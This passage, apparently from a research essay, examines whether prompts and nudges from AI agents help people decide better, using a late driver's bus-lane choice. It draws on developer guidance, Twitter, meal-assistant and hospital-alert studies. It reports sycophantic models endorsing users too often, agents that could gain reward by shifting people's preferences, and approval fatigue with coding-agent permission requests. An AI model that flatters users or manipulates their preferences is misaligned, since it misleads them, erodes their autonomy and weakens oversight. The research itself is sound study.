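| Low | Nudge System 2 | Person decides alone |
| Medium | Nudge System 1 | Nudge metacognition |
| High | Machine decides alone | Nudge System 2 |

The proposal's text is inconsistent about the cell where the machine is highly confident and has the better record. It first reserves System 1 nudges for this case, but later matches the table, in which the machine should decide alone.

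Ganapini and colleagues designed this table to support good decisions, human agency and learning. They intend other designers to adapt it to other values, and suggest that designers could prevent the machine from deciding on its own where the risks are too high. The current table does not factor in how much harm a mistake would do, so a machine with medium confidence would use the same nudge for a harmless shortcut as for an irreversible one.

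Only the System 2 and metacognitive nudges resemble a reconsideration prompt. When the late driver signals to enter the lane, a System 2 nudge would display "Suggestion: stay in the queue", and a metacognitive nudge would offer her a second opinion. A System 1 nudge would display "Stay in this lane" before she had thought about it, which might keep her out of the lane but wouldn't help her find out what she endorses.

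A bigger problem is that the table depends on past performance, which presupposes a known right answer. Nobody can look one up for the late driver, so the designer has to choose a measure, and the choice can decide who comes out ahead:

- If performance means obeying the rule, a machine that always waits has a perfect record.
- If it means arriving on time, a driver who uses the lane may do better than the machine.
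- If it means matching what the driver usually does, the machine can hardly outperform her.
- If it means matching what she would endorse, someone has to find that out first.

The proposal reports no experiment and ends with seven research questions, including whether recommendations from AI produce a strong anchoring effect, whether people will accept such nudges, and whether people and machines decide better together than either does alone. Ganapini and colleagues plan to test whether people learn from the system by measuring how well they decide on their own before and after using it. They also plan to test whether people keep their agency by checking whether anyone departs from the machine's nudges. But a person may follow every nudge because she agrees with it, or reject one because she distrusts machines, so departures alone would be a poor measure of agency.

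### What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on how their AI assistants should behave, including when they should ask questions. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says agents should also fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention the guidance on asking questions.

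This fits the expected-loss rule, because a question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. If the late driver tells her car to take the quickest route, the software may need to ask whether that includes bus lanes. It has no reason to ask if there are none on the way.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives similar advice. It says Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it criticizes checking in more than necessary on simple tasks.

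Asking what someone meant is different from objecting to what they want. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, outlines an earlier Model Spec and lists a guideline on clarifying questions separately from one headed "Highlight possible misalignments". Under Anthropic's guidance, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug as asked. Claude can also express concern when someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, but it should respect the decision.

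Anthropic sets limits on this deference. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. It doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when a user asks for them. When Claude declines part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly doing the work badly. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked for. By that standard, software would be more at fault for entering the bus lane unprompted than for entering it on the driver's instructions.

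Some of this guidance conflicts with the proposals for alerts and nudges. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to lecture or moralise when a person hasn't asked for ethical guidance, which seems to rule out telling the driver that she is about to do something unethical. But it does want Claude to volunteer information that a person would probably want, so Claude could tell her that a full bus is behind her. Anthropic also forbids persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. A System 1 nudge exploits the anchoring bias, so an assistant that followed this guidance could arguably never use one. Anthropic adds that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

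Anthropic also uses a standard close to reflective endorsement. It accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse that kind of reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The same standard could apply to an agent's prompts to reconsider. A driver might welcome reminders about bus lanes but not about her speed, and she could choose these settings before setting off, when she has more time to think than in traffic.

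Written guidance doesn't show whether assistants ask at the right time. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, but a model could do well on such tests overall and still ask too many or too few questions. In their review, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also found few tests of whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

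A useful test would have to penalise needless questions as well as missed ones. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, ten of which are unclear enough that it needs to ask about them. One agent asks about all 100 and so never misses a necessary question. Another asks about eight of the ten unclear tasks and five of the 90 clear ones. If an agent loses one point for each question it asks and seven for each necessary question it misses, the first loses 100 points and the second loses 27 (13 + 2 × 7). A test that counted only missed questions would wrongly rank the first agent higher. To run such a test on moral choices, researchers would need to know what each person would have endorsed, because that determines which questions were necessary.

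## Do people decide better when asked to reconsider?

People sometimes change a decision when asked to reconsider it, but experiments offer little evidence that they then decide better by their own standards. Researchers can easily count changed decisions, but to show that the changes were improvements, they need either a correct answer or the person's own later judgment.

### A window that asks "are you sure?"

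In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, a window opened after every choice, showing which patient was about to get the kidney. Participants had to click "Yes, continue" or "No, go back". They went back in fewer than 2% of trials on every repeated question, yet on the three controversial questions, 12 to 14% of their answers differed from their own usual answer. Even if every return had followed an unusual answer, participants would have caught only about one in seven of those answers.

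A bare "are you sure?" therefore seems to catch mainly slips of the hand. The window gave participants no new information or reason to doubt their choice, so they had nothing new to consider. The late driver would be in the same position if her car only asked her to confirm that she wanted the bus lane.

Everyone in the study saw the window, so this wasn't a controlled test of prompts. The researchers used the window to count mistakes, not to make people think. Someone who completed all ten sessions saw it 600 times and probably learned to click through it. Some of the unusual answers may also have been changes of mind, not mistakes.

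### A prompt before an offensive reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a controlled experiment with 219,052 Twitter users. For six weeks in 2021, a program scored people's replies to one another for threats, harassment and personal attacks. When a reply scored above a threshold, the program randomly assigned its writer to one of two groups for the rest of the experiment. One group could post as usual. The other saw a prompt, at most twice a day, that displayed the reply and let them send, edit or delete it.

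Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and found 37 less offensive and 3 more offensive. Of the other 60, 23 had no real change and 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. So about 17% of prompted replies were either edited to be less offensive (8%) or cancelled (9%).

In the invented example of an adviser watching the late driver, a prompt was worthwhile if it made her reconsider more than about 17% of the time. The Twitter result suggests such a rate is realistic, and some people who sent their reply unchanged may have reconsidered it too. But someone writing a reply can stop to think before sending it, while a driver has to reconsider while the car is moving.

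Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group, but about as many replies overall. The fall was much smaller than 17% partly because most offensive replies drew no prompt (only about two per user qualified). The prompts also seemed to affect what people wrote later, since 13% fewer users in the prompted group wrote five or more replies that qualified. Other people were also slightly less likely to respond offensively to prompted users' replies (2.9% of responses, compared with 3.1% in the other group).

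Prompts became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Even users who went on to receive five or more prompts cancelled as often at their first prompt as those who received only one.

These results show that the prompt changed decisions and reduced something most people dislike. Before the experiment, annotators had judged 95% of a sample of qualifying replies to be toxic, but the people who wrote such replies may disagree. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that someone defending himself against abuse might see the prompt as unjustified. They didn't ask users whether they were later glad to have changed or cancelled a reply.

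The closest thing to a measure of regret was how often people deleted tweets after posting them. The researchers expected prompted users to delete fewer, but prompted users deleted about as many as the others (18.02 per user, compared with 17.96). The test was very unlikely to detect an effect, because the prompts led the average user to cancel or tone down only about 0.33 replies. Even if users would otherwise have posted and then deleted all of those replies, the difference would have been smaller than the standard error of 0.41. Twitter funded the research and employed all three researchers at the time.

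### Thinking before seeing the machine's answer

Researchers can test whether people decide better by using questions with known answers. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI assistant offered suggestions, and the researchers made it pick the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

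Some participants worked alone, and some saw the assistant's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to interrupt quick thinking. They had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The System 2 nudge in Ganapini and colleagues' framework also works by asking people for their own answer first.

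The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient.

| | No assistant | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the assistant got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People were much less accurate when they saw a wrong suggestion first. Anchoring may explain this, but participants may also have followed the assistant because it was usually right. Cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy, although people still did better with no assistant on the questions where its suggestion was wrong.

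Forcing people to think didn't improve their accuracy overall. The averages imply that when the assistant was right, participants found the ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. On these rough figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the assistant is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A designer can't tell whether forcing would help the late driver without knowing how often the learned constraint is wrong by the driver's own standards.

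The designs may also help some people more than others. When the assistant was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with cognitive forcing, up from 2%. For the rest, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the assistant was wrong, so a company that relied on user ratings to choose its prompts might pick bad ones.

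### Alerts that people stop reading

Hospital software has long interrupted doctors to warn them about dangerous prescriptions, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. Another review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, gives the same range for drug safety alerts but attributes it to a different study, so the reviews may be repeating one older figure instead of confirming each other.

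A doctor may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they know of an exception, so *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or inattention. At one medical centre described in the review of shared decision support, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. Staff were right to dismiss those, but about four alerts per admission did matter, and staff could easily miss them after dismissing the other 44.

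More specific alerts may do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Prescribers accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts, but only 40% when the patient had a record of taking such a drug, compared with 96% for other patients. Prescribers may have known that a patient tolerated the drug, or they may have been renewing a prescription out of habit, and the acceptance rate can't distinguish between the two.

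Sending more alerts may make people less attentive to each one. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The survey was taken at one point in time, so busy shifts could have caused both the extra alerts and the lower vigilance. Making alerts harder to dismiss can also cause harm. The review of computerized alerts describes one that came close to blocking prescriptions outright and led to clinically important delays in treatment.

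Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and stops showing them. If the late driver's car did this, it would interrupt her less often, but it would also stop asking about the rules she breaks most, because she would dismiss those prompts every time.

Programmers who use AI coding agents face a similar stream of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so careful users would approve nearly all of them. If 3% of commands were harmful, a user who rejected exactly those would have the same approval rate as one who rejected 3% at random. To tell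 these users apart, a company could insert test requests that a careful user should reject and count how many users approve.

Anthropic responded by asking less often. It reports that the new default mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that customers who adopted it finished about 25% more code changes. These are the company's figures about its own product. The requests also differ from reconsideration prompts in that they concern the agent's next action rather than the person's. Both still depend on people reading them.

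### Advice that agrees with the user

An assistant can also fail by wrongly telling people that they were right. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 forum posts in which people described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

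Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects of such advice. Two of them had already appeared in a 2025 preprint with the same title. In one of the three, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than the others did. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those whose behaviour the assistant had endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

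The experiments had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much endorsement made people less willing to apologise and how much criticism made them more willing. Forum readers had judged who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but no outsider judged the real ones. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured participants' views straight after the advice, so the results can't show which decisions people stood by later.

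*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that did not talk to an AI, and found a different result. Its 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then decided either after talking to an AI or without doing so.

The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who started out leaning in opposite directions, the conversations narrowed the gap in choices by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be even more sycophantic, the gap was no longer significantly different from the gap without AI.

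People who move away from their first leaning don't necessarily decide better. On tasks with a correct answer, the conversations raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so people decided somewhat better. On the other tasks, the only measure was how confident people were that they had made the best decision for themselves. Confidence rose by 0.12 standard deviations, but this is weak evidence of better decisions, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery also makes people surer of themselves.

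The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mostly agreeable conversation with no conversation. People also have more reason to defend themselves when they quarrel with a friend than when they forecast a share price. An assistant that mostly agreed with the late driver might still help her if it mentioned the full bus behind her, but not if it told her only that she deserved to be on time.

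An agent whose standard is the driver's own habits has much the same fault, even if it never flatters her.

### Can a prompt create the view it claims to detect?

If the agent instead uses a penalty learned from everyone on the driver's road, it will push her toward other people's habits, including habits they might not endorse themselves. She can ignore the prompt, but she may think the system knows better.

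In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) discuss a version of this problem in which users set the standard. They respond to a proposal by Giubilini and Savulescu for software that would give people moral advice based on values they had declared beforehand. Liu and colleagues object that people's values change with time and context, so the advice may rest on values a person no longer holds. They also doubt that anyone is ever free enough of bias to enter her "true" values.

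They agree with other critics that people who only have to accept or reject advice could lose practice in moral judgement (moral deskilling). But they add that people can reject advice, ignore it or look for a second opinion. The high override rates in hospitals support this, although doctors have professional knowledge to judge an alert with, and the late driver may have only a vague sense that the rule is silly.

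More seriously, repeated prompts could change what she endorses. Suppose she would endorse a penalty of four minutes, the program has learned one of ten, and each prompt moves her a tenth of the remaining way towards the program's figure. After 20 prompts, she would endorse about 9.3 minutes, and researchers who asked her then would conclude that the program had been nearly right. If the program had instead started with a penalty of one minute, she would have ended at about 1.4, and they would have drawn the same conclusion.

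The driver's agreement after the prompts is therefore poor evidence that she already held the constraint. Researchers could randomly give drivers prompts based on different penalties, all within a range that reasonable people might accept. If drivers come to endorse whichever penalty they received, the prompts are creating the endorsement.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. The researchers extend the Markov decision process so that these preferences can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. They show that a method that ignores such changes can reward a system for shifting people's preferences in ways they may not want. For example, an agent rewarded whenever the driver agreed with its prompts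 could earn more reward by making her easier to please.

Judging the agent by what the person wants is a limited safeguard, because the agent may change what she wants. At four minutes, the late driver would object to being talked into ten, but at ten she might be grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the agent should aim for and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious. An agent that spoke only when it was certain not to change her values could seldom tell her about the bus.

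Yet people often welcome having their views changed. If the driver drops her objection to the rule because she has learned that cars in the lane hold up a full bus, she has a reason she can check and explain, which she wouldn't have if she had dropped it because she was tired of the prompts.

### Evidence, reasons on both sides and corrections

One way to answer the autonomy objection is to show people the evidence behind a prompt. The car could display whose driving it learned the rule from, how many trips it used and how uncertain the rule is. The driver could then give little weight to a rule learned from strangers.

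The meal experiment suggests that this isn't enough. Every participant who saw a suggestion could also see an explanation with figures for carbohydrates and flavour, yet those who saw both immediately did very badly when the assistant was wrong. Some also saw how confident the assistant was, but this made no significant difference. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated advice lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Evidence may help people only if they form their own view first.

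Another reply is to give reasons on both sides. A prompt could say that the lane would save the driver six minutes and that a full bus is close behind her. Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to testing this, because they randomly varied how one-sided the AI was. The more one-sided version moved people less from their first leanings. But that version also flattered people more, and no group received equal numbers of arguments for and against, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of balance. The prompt's writer also has to choose the reasons, and could steer the driver by mentioning a full bus but not an injured passenger.

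The third reply is to let people correct the constraint itself. The driver could tell her car that a lane with one bus an hour deserves a smaller penalty, or that it should never question her when she has an injured passenger. This would help with outdated values. In the orchard study by Blair and colleagues, a third of participants revised their comments when the system let them, so at least some people would use such an option. The study didn't test whether revising led people to make more choices they later endorsed.

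Corrections can also go wrong if people make them at a bad moment. A driver who is late and annoyed might turn off every rule that slows her down, and the program would record this as her considered view. The car could save her correction and ask her to confirm it that evening, when she has nothing to gain from a smaller penalty.
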